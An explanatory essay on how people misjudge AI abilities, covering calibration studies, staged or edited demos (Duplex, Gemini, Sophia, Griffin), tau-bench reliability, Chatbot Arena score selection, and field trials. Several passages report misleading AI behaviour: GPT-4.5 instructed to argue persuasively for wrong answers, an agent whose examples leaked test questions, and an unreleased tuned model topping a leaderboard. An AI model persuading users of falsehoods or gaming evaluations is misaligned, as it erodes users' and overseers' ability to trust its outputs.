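Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After trying A, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic and gives it the 100 arithmetic questions. After trying B, the user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all 300.

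| | Questions given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

B is the better model but is less accurate in use. It also gets 100 more questions right, so whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each right answer is worth one point and each wrong answer loses $c$ points, A scores 100 and B scores $200 - 100c$, so B is the better choice only if $c$ is less than 1. Someone brainstorming should probably prefer B, while someone calculating doses of medicine should prefer A.

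To find out whether real models behave like B, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. Let $b$ be the strength of someone's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer a question correctly, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

Confidence earns points when the model is right, and doubt earns points when it is wrong. The number $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 should use a model when it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and someone with an $\alpha$ of 99 should use it only when the chance is at least 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and divided the result by the highest possible average.

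GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). A likely reason is that GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, so people who see one of its answers become more confident that it will answer all related questions correctly, including those it will get wrong.

This result suggests that people were slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes, but it doesn't show that a cautious user would suffer more mistakes with GPT-4 than with a weaker model. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible average removes the credit for getting fewer wrong. The eight scores at that threshold also ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they came from a program's estimates of people's beliefs.

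### One intelligence or several abilities

How far people generalise depends partly on whether they think a machine has one ability or many. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and the score of another player, either a person or an AI system.

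The researchers picked AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human players. A third of the participants never learned any scores. On average, they expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. The rest saw the real scores after every set and adjusted their guesses quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly after that. By the end, those paired with one of the stronger players still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than the equally accurate person.

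Kelly and colleagues analysed the guesses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on $a - d$, where $a$ is ability and $d$ is difficulty. They applied the method to the scores that participants expected, to estimate the ability each participant attributed to the other player. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted the guesses better than one with a single ability, so people could see that an AI was better at some topics than at others.

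Participants expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even though the real scores showed similar patterns for both. Someone who saw an AI do badly on art history would also expect it to do worse on video games. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

The bias may seem to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that people rarely generalise from one question to another, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Kelly's participants saw scores on whole sets of questions, and all four topics belonged to the same trivia game, whereas Vafa's participants saw a single answer, often to a question from an unrelated field. It seems reasonable to expect people to generalise more from a long conversation than from one reply.

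Participants in Kelly's experiment overestimated how strongly the AI systems' abilities were correlated. These systems were question-answering models from before 2023 that the researchers had deliberately matched to people, so the experiment does not show whether the same belief would be wrong about current models.

### Human difficulty as a yardstick

People judge one another's ability partly by the difficulty of what they get right or wrong. In an invented example, 1% of good mathematics students and 20% of weak ones fail an easy question, while 60% of good students and 90% of weak ones fail a hard one. Failing the easy question raises the odds that a student is weak by a factor of 20, but failing the hard one raises them by a factor of only 1.5.

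Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to machines. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right overall, compared with 67% for the adults. But it got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty for the adults, so a mistake on an easy question was no stronger a sign that ChatGPT's mathematics was poor than a mistake on a hard one.

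Participants still used human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance. For each 10 percentage points of extra difficulty, they expected another person's chance of success to fall by about 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by about 3.2, but ChatGPT's actual chance hardly fell. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than a hard one, and gained more after it got a hard question right than an easy one.

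This can explain why a fluent discussion of contract law impresses people, since few of them could manage it themselves. It explains less well why small talk impresses them. Nearly everyone can chat, so chatting well is evidence of very little ability by human standards. People impressed by a machine's small talk are presumably comparing it with what they expect of machines.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether a long series of results would correct the error. Participants chose between human and AI workers on easy and hard mathematics questions. The AI was right 66% of the time on both kinds, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy questions and 23% on the hard ones. Participants made 60 practice choices and saw after each one whether the worker they had picked was right. They then chose who would do 10 questions of each kind.

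The best choice was to use people for the easy questions and AI for the hard ones, which would give about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using only AI and 10.1 for using only people. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human features, only 15% used it for everything and 73% made the best choice.

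With just 117 participants, these percentages are imprecise. Still, both groups dealt with the same AI, and the group to whom it seemed more like a person was more likely to assume that its success on hard questions meant it would also be better at easy ones. That assumption would be safe with most people. Here it lost participants little more than one question in 20, while refusing to use the AI at all would have lost them more than four.

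### When one odd mistake costs too much trust

Underestimating AI can be more harmful than overestimating it, and the same standard can lead people to do either. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second set of tests with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey was accurate overall, but it sometimes misinterpreted a question and answered a different one.

Dreyfuss and Raux explain their design with the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer is to explain where in the car to install the seat, and another is to recommend a brand of baby food. A person might easily make the first mistake but would hardly ever make the second.

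The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which both answers were equally useless but one was much less reasonable by human standards. They showed the more reasonable answers to 451 current or expecting parents and the less reasonable ones to 454 others. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further in the second group. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable answers, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones. Few went on to use it, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second.

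The parents who rejected Dewey because of a strange mistake turned down a chatbot that would probably have helped them. Some doubt was understandable, since the researchers had shown them only mistakes and a bizarre answer from an unfamiliar program is some evidence against it. But the parents treated the mistake as seriously as if a person had made it. A doctor who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food might be ill, while a chatbot that did the same may only have misread a sentence.

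First impressions may make misjudgments of AI ability worse. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people who first saw a system's weaknesses went on to underestimate it. The paper also describes a tendency to decide once and for all whether a language model can do something. Someone who made such a judgment in 2023 because a chatbot miscounted the letters in a word could be badly wrong about the models of 2026.

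### Whether experience corrects the error

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn through regular use how far they can rely on an assistant. They gave students assistants that were always right or always wrong. The students answered 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and could change their answers afterwards.

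The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the third of four experiments, the fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Both assistants then argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who accepted the wrong answer.

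| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see it | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the unhelpful assistant. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Across the experiments, trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building slowly as the assistant proved itself.

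Feedback could also mislead students. Two-thirds of those who had seen the assistant answer four questions correctly let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. They were right about its record but relied on that record for a question the assistant got wrong. People can learn from feedback on a few questions whether an assistant is generally reliable, but not which of its next answers to doubt.

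Conversation itself made the wrong answers more persuasive, even though there was no good evidence for them. Of the students who received only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer, 17% accepted the wrong answer in the final round, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it.

People were better judges when they knew something about the subject. The first two experiments opened with conversations about questions that students felt confident about. In these, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, being right gave it no advantage. That is unfortunate, because people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible, so an assistant that made honest mistakes might be less convincing.

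Outside the laboratory, users may never look for the feedback that would correct them. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in a web browser. Participants trusted answers more if they came with citations, but didn't feel the need to check the citations. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording. The wording is sometimes at fault, but users who blame it may not think less of the assistant after a failure.

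In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people overestimated how much time AI saves on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, correcting a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group estimated how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their estimates of the time without AI were accurate, but their estimates of the time with AI were only half the actual time. On the easiest tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working without it, largely because people had to write a prompt.

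Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with it and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Some of the difference in choices may have been habit, because the researchers measured them immediately afterwards.

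Longer experience may not help much more. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 1,237 people, found that frequent AI users were no better at estimating its speed than people who rarely used it. The tasks felt easier with AI even when they took just as long, and people may have mistaken less effort for less time. Both studies used GPT-4o, an older model, on short tasks. The chatbot did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks in the companion study, so the results provide little evidence about how much time AI saves on work that takes hours.

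## Demonstrations chosen to impress: cases and the arithmetic of selection

People who watch a demonstration see only what its maker chose to show them, whereas users who misjudge a chatbot have at least seen some of its ordinary answers.

A maker can improve a demonstration by trying several times and showing the best attempt, editing the recording, picking a task that suits the system, or having people do part of the work without telling the audience. Unlike the best of ten attempts, an edited video may show something the system never did. But all four practices make a weak system more likely to look good, so an impressive performance is weaker evidence than it appears.

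### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two phone calls at the company's developer conference. In one, a program called Duplex booked a haircut. In the other, it tried to reserve a restaurant table. It coped well when the person who answered misunderstood it and then explained that a party of four didn't need a reservation. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and neither person seemed to realise that the caller was a machine.

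Google was more modest in a post on its research blog that day. It said that Duplex could converse naturally only on narrow subjects for which Google had trained it intensively, and that it "cannot carry out general conversations". Google also disclosed that Duplex monitored its own calls and passed those it couldn't complete to a human operator, but most people who heard the recordings would not have looked at the blog.

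Later that month, Axios raised the possibility that the recordings had been edited. Neither business in them gave its name when answering the phone, but all of the more than two dozen salons and restaurants that Axios called did. Google would not identify the businesses or say whether it had edited the calls. That summer, Google let reporters answer Duplex's calls themselves, which was much better evidence that the program could do what the recordings showed. By then, Duplex also introduced itself as an automated service.

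Another year passed before Google disclosed how often Duplex worked without human help. In May 2019 it told the New York Times that people made about 25% of the calls placed through Duplex and stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so Duplex completed about 64% of calls by itself ($0.75 \times 0.85$). Duplex did worse in the newspaper's own test, where people made three of the four successful bookings. A rate of 64% was respectable for 2019, but nobody could have estimated it from two recordings.

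### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video, *Hands-on with Gemini*. In it, someone draws a duck, hides a ball under cups and makes hand gestures, and a voice comments as though the model were watching and listening. Google disclosed in a note under the YouTube video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

More importantly, the note did not mention that Google had made the video by giving Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts, which Google disclosed to Bloomberg's Parmy Olson the next day. A Google blog post for developers listed many of these prompts. In the video, the person silently makes three gestures and the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors. But the blog post shows that Gemini had received three photographs with the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

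Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". That is a fair defence of the individual answers, as Gemini did identify the game. But the editing made Gemini appear to follow a live scene and decide when to speak, which is much harder than answering a question about three chosen photographs with a hint attached.

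Google's video was poor evidence that the company would soon have an assistant that could discuss live video, because Google could have made it whether or not such an assistant was going to work. Viewers who drew that conclusion were still right. Five months after the video, Google showed a prototype called Project Astra discussing live video, in footage it said it had filmed in continuous takes.

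### Sophia

The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face. In 2017, Sophia appeared on television and at the United Nations. That October, a journalist interviewed the robot on stage in Riyadh. When he raised the dangers of AI, it replied that he had been reading too much Elon Musk. He then announced that Saudi Arabia had made the robot a citizen.

Audiences could not tell how much of such a performance people had written in advance. The next month Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, explained Sophia's software to Quartz. For speeches, staff loaded a text for the robot to recite. In conversation, it could use a chatbot that chose among prewritten replies, a method similar to ELIZA's. The company also used Sophia for more ambitious research, so the robot could be reciting a script one day and running an experimental program another.

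Goertzel told The Verge that it was not ideal for people to think Sophia had human-level intelligence, but he also saw an advantage. He said few people would follow an explanation of his logic software, but when he shows them a smiling robot face, "they get the feeling that AGI may indeed be nearby". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks.) When Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, attacked the performances as a conjuring trick in January 2018, a reply on the robot's Twitter account said that it was a bit hurt and did not pretend to be what it wasn't. Of the four cases here, Sophia's appearances were the weakest evidence of ability, because a machine that cannot converse can still give an excellent interview from a script.

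### Tavus's one-minute calls

*Griffin*, an announcement the San Francisco company Tavus published on 1 October 2026, introduced a model that generates a person's face, voice and gestures during a live video call. Tavus described it as the first model to pass a "real-time, video Turing test". After a one-minute call, 48% of participants thought they had talked to a real person.

The figure comes from 26 of 54 people, according to *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. A sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 61%. Under the same procedure, only 2.4% had taken the company's previous system for a person, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. Three weeks before announcing Griffin, Tavus had advertised a component of that earlier system as "the closest AI has ever come" to passing the Turing test face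 to face. Both statements may be true, since a system can come closer than any before it and still rarely be mistaken for a person.

Tavus stated the one-minute limit prominently, but a minute leaves time for only a greeting and perhaps two or three questions, and the callers did not know beforehand what they would be talking to. Seeming human for a minute is harder on video than in text because expressions and timing also have to be right. The callers' verdicts are good evidence that Griffin can do this, but hardly any evidence about what else it can do.

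Each caller had only one partner, so the 50% mark of a three-party test does not apply. Griffin's 48% should instead be compared with how often people accept a real stranger on the same kind of call. Griffin is far behind if that rate is 95%, but nearly level if callers are so suspicious that they accept real people only 55% of the time.

The limits were easily lost when others repeated the claim. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth took the claim to mean that people cannot tell Griffin from a real person, and did not mention the one-minute limit when he introduced it. Seth was warning about fraud and loneliness, and a convincing minute may be enough for fraud. But the omission would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether Griffin could get through an hour-long job interview.

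Tavus released a version called Griffin-Lite only to selected testers, on the grounds that people could mistake it for a human, and said it was developing compulsory disclosure. This caution is reasonable, but it means few outsiders can repeat the test with longer calls or better questions. A video conversation benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made by the chip company NVIDIA provides some independent evidence in Griffin's favour. Griffin-Lite scored higher than the publicly available models compared with it, though it still responded more slowly than people do.

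### The best of many attempts

If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a demonstrator who makes $k$ attempts and shows only the best one will have a success to show with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The probability that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$.

| Chance of success each time | At least one success in ten | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.0003% |
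| 50% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

A system that fails four times out of five will usually succeed at least once in ten attempts, which gives its maker a good recording to show. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system succeeds 90% or 20% of the time. One success on a single attempt has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the better system. If the maker tried ten times and showed one success, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the recording barely helps the viewer decide. Eight successes in eight attempts, all of them shown, would have a ratio of about 170,000.

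Viewers rarely know how many attempts there were, so they can't tell from the recording alone whether it is strong or weak evidence.

Researchers who test AI systems use two measures that correspond to the last two columns of the table. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If a system has tried a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

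$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. For example, if a system succeeds in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Researchers then average the results over all tasks.

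Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily check the answers and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests on several versions of a program. An airline's customer gets only one attempt, and the airline needs nearly all of those attempts to succeed.

### tau-bench

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for this second kind of work. Their benchmark, usually written tau-bench, tests agents, which are language models that can use software tools. Each agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and be very brief. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's written rules and update the records.

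At the end of the conversation, a program scores the agent by comparing the shop's or airline's database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as the amount of a refund. How pleasant or human the agent sounds does not affect the score. This kind of scoring is close to what Shieber wanted when he contrasted withdrawing money with "doing finance". However, an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm can still score full marks.

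In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If every shop task had been equally hard, a 61.2% success rate would have produced a pass^8 of about 2%. If the agent had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, its pass^8 would have been about 61%. The actual result lies between the two, so the agent could do some tasks reliably but was unreliable on many others.

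Yao and colleagues also examined one attempt at each of the 115 shop tasks. The agent failed 40, four of them because the customer's instructions were faulty. In just over half of the other 36, it entered the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it could discuss lamps sensibly but order the wrong one.

A further experiment shows how a good score can mislead even without selection. Without the written rules, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of its success on the shop tasks apparently came from common sense, so someone who inferred from them that it was good at following company policy would have overestimated how well it would do on the airline tasks.

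Average scores have risen a great deal since then. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a page that collects published results, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026, with 91.9% on the shop tasks. If that is the success rate for single attempts, pass^8 must be between 51%, if all tasks are equally hard, and 92%, if the agent always fails the same tasks. A company deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds unsupervised would want to know where in that range it falls.

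Repeated trials suggest that consistency has improved more slowly than average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on every task in tau-bench's airline section and in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy had risen much more. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five runs.

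Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate $\hat p$ is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. A model that improves from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore scores as less consistent, even though it has become more useful. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. An airline would still have a practical problem, because its customers would receive different outcomes for the same request.

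The benchmark itself has needed correction. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page records that the university removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test questions. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese counterpart, reports that tau-bench still contains invalid tasks and that its method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. Small differences between models on tau-bench are therefore unreliable, though such errors can hardly explain a rise from 61% to 92%.

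Newer tests require longer runs of success. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades agents by the records they leave behind and tests whether they can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 12% chance of twenty straight successes. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

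### Chatbot Arena

Selection can also distort a public ranking in which thousands of people vote. On Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

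In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, but their data covered about two million votes and 243 models.

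The problem arises because every score contains some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. A company that could discard the lower score would have ranked above four more models without improving its own.

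The gain grows with the number of versions. A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of roughly 11. With ten identical copies, the best score would be about 17 points too high on average, and with 27 it would be about 22 points too high. Real versions differ in quality as well as luck, so the best of them will usually lead by more. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

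LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the criticism. It told TechCrunch that it is not unfair to one company if another submits more versions, and it invited everyone to submit more. On X, it argued that the paper's simulations confused selection with bias. It said that the basketball player Stephen Curry has a better shooting record than the average professional, but nobody thinks that being the best of many players inflates his record.

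The comparison holds where the versions really differ. A company that builds ten versions and releases the best one has a better model, which should score higher. But Curry's record rests on thousands of shots, while the two identical copies were, in effect, the same player on two different nights. New votes after a model's release will gradually reveal how much of its score was luck, provided that people are voting on the model the company released. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by testing their persona prompt again in new games.

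Meta's case did not meet that condition. In April 2025 it advertised a second-place score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had "optimized for conversationality" and did not release. The downloadable version later ranked about thirty places lower. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Even a score free of luck would mainly reflect what Arena's users like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of requests drawn from the site. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained on no Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of its training examples came from Arena, but it improved little on the other tasks they tried. Large companies received far more of this data than academic laboratories, so some of their lead may have come from practice on the kinds of questions Arena users ask.

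### What one success can prove

Selected demonstrations can still be useful. A single genuine, unaided success proves that a system can do the task at least once under those conditions, however many failures the maker discarded. For some purposes, that is enough. A correct proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first. One success also matters when assessing the risk of computer attacks, because an attacker can often keep trying until something works.

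The requirement that the system act unaided is the difficult one. The reporters who answered Duplex's calls could confirm that it was able to make a booking, but people who watched Sophia in Riyadh could confirm only that the robot had produced some well-timed sentences.

Critics can select examples too. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly. Someone who asks it 100 questions has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake to post online, and many people will see the post if the mistake is foolish. The post would prove that the chatbot can fail in that way, but a reader who took it as typical would make the same error as someone who thought Duplex never needed help.

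## From conversation to useful work: field trials and deployed systems

The most direct way to test whether a system that talks well about a job can do it is to give it the job and measure the results. Researchers and companies have tried this with medical advice, customer service and shopkeeping.

### Medical advice

Language models do well in medical licensing exams and can explain symptoms clearly, so they seem like good advisers for someone deciding whether to see a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

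Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to join a control group and use whatever method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

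When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users, so its rate works out to a little under half of responses. Model users were no better or worse than the control group at deciding what to do, and about 43% of all responses on that question were right.

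Even alone, the models named the condition in 95% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Someone who knew only the first figure would probably have guessed that the second was much higher.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Responses with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
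| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and the models did not do this well enough. The models wrote fluently throughout but still failed at this part of conversation, so small talk with a chatbot does not show whether it can take a medical history.

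The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of the suggestions were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were right, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

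Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the study. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. Tau-bench also uses a language model as the customer, so its scores may overstate how well an agent would serve real customers, who forget to mention things.

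Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the control group did better because it contained different people. But the participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who were really ill might have described them more carefully or panicked. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask much better questions, though only a new trial could show whether its users would do better. The result that seems likely to last is that a model's own score can be a very poor guide to how much it helps its users.

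### Failures that users do not notice

A person who leaves a conversation like this with the wrong answer may well think it went fine. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for such cases in about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations held between May 2023 and July 2025 by people who got free access in return for sharing their chats.

Potts and Sudhof had language models label each conversation for the user's skill with AI, the difficulty of the task and any failures. They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the model, and invisible if the conversation seemed to end well even though the model had failed. In a typical invisible failure, the model confidently gives false information and the user accepts it, or the model answers a slightly different question and neither side mentions it.

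| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Failures that were wholly invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Conversations with a wholly invisible failure | 14% | 21% |

The last row, which follows from the other two, shows a much smaller gap than the middle one. Skilled users had more failures overall because they had far more visible ones. Their tasks were harder, averaging 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users, and they were more likely to object when an answer was wrong. When a conversation failed, the least skilled users were more likely to leave with no sign that anything was wrong. But about a fifth of skilled users' failures were mixed, with both visible and invisible signs. If those are included, skilled users had an unnoticed problem in about 26% of conversations, compared with 21%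 for the least skilled.

The link between skill and noticing failures comes partly from how the two were defined. The labelling model rated users as skilled if they questioned and refined the AI's answers, and questioning an answer also makes a failure visible. Nobody asked the users whether they had got what they wanted, and someone who stopped typing may have been satisfied. After adjusting for task difficulty and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof still found that skilled users succeeded more often. But they only observed users' habits, so it is uncertain how much a novice would gain by learning to question answers.

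If even about a fifth of novices' chats fail without their noticing, a user's good impression of a chatbot is based partly on chats that failed. A company that relies on complaints to measure its chatbot's performance will miss the same failures.

### Customer service with and without staff

Language models have been more clearly useful in customer service when they advise the staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that was introducing an assistant based on a language model. During chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore.

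The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly.

A staged introduction is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the company chose who went first, but it is much better than comparing one year with the next, when the product and the customers may also have changed. The economists measured the work of people and a model together, however, so the 15% gain is little evidence of how the assistant would have done on its own. A support agent who knows the product can discard a bad suggestion before the customer sees it, which most participants in the medical trial could not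 do.

The Swedish payments company Klarna went further and let a chatbot deal with customers directly. In February 2024, it announced that the chatbot, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and, by the company's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and the time to resolve a problem had dropped from 11 minutes to under two.

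These figures are good evidence that the chatbot handled an enormous number of conversations, but much weaker evidence that it did the job as well as people had. Klarna did not assign customers to the chatbot or to a person at random, and if human agents received the harder third of the chats, their times would look worse for that reason alone. The fall in repeat inquiries could mean that the chatbot solved more problems the first time, but some customers may have given up.

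In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. He said it had focused too much on cost, which resulted in "lower quality". But Klarna kept the chatbot, and that November it said the chatbot was doing the equivalent work of 853 agents, more than in the original announcement.

The later statements can be reconciled with the first. A chatbot can answer most customers adequately and still do badly with a minority whose problems are unusual, and the average satisfaction score might hardly change. Klarna could have measured this by sending a small random sample of ordinary chats to human agents and comparing the outcomes, including whether each customer's problem had been solved.

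### A shop in an office

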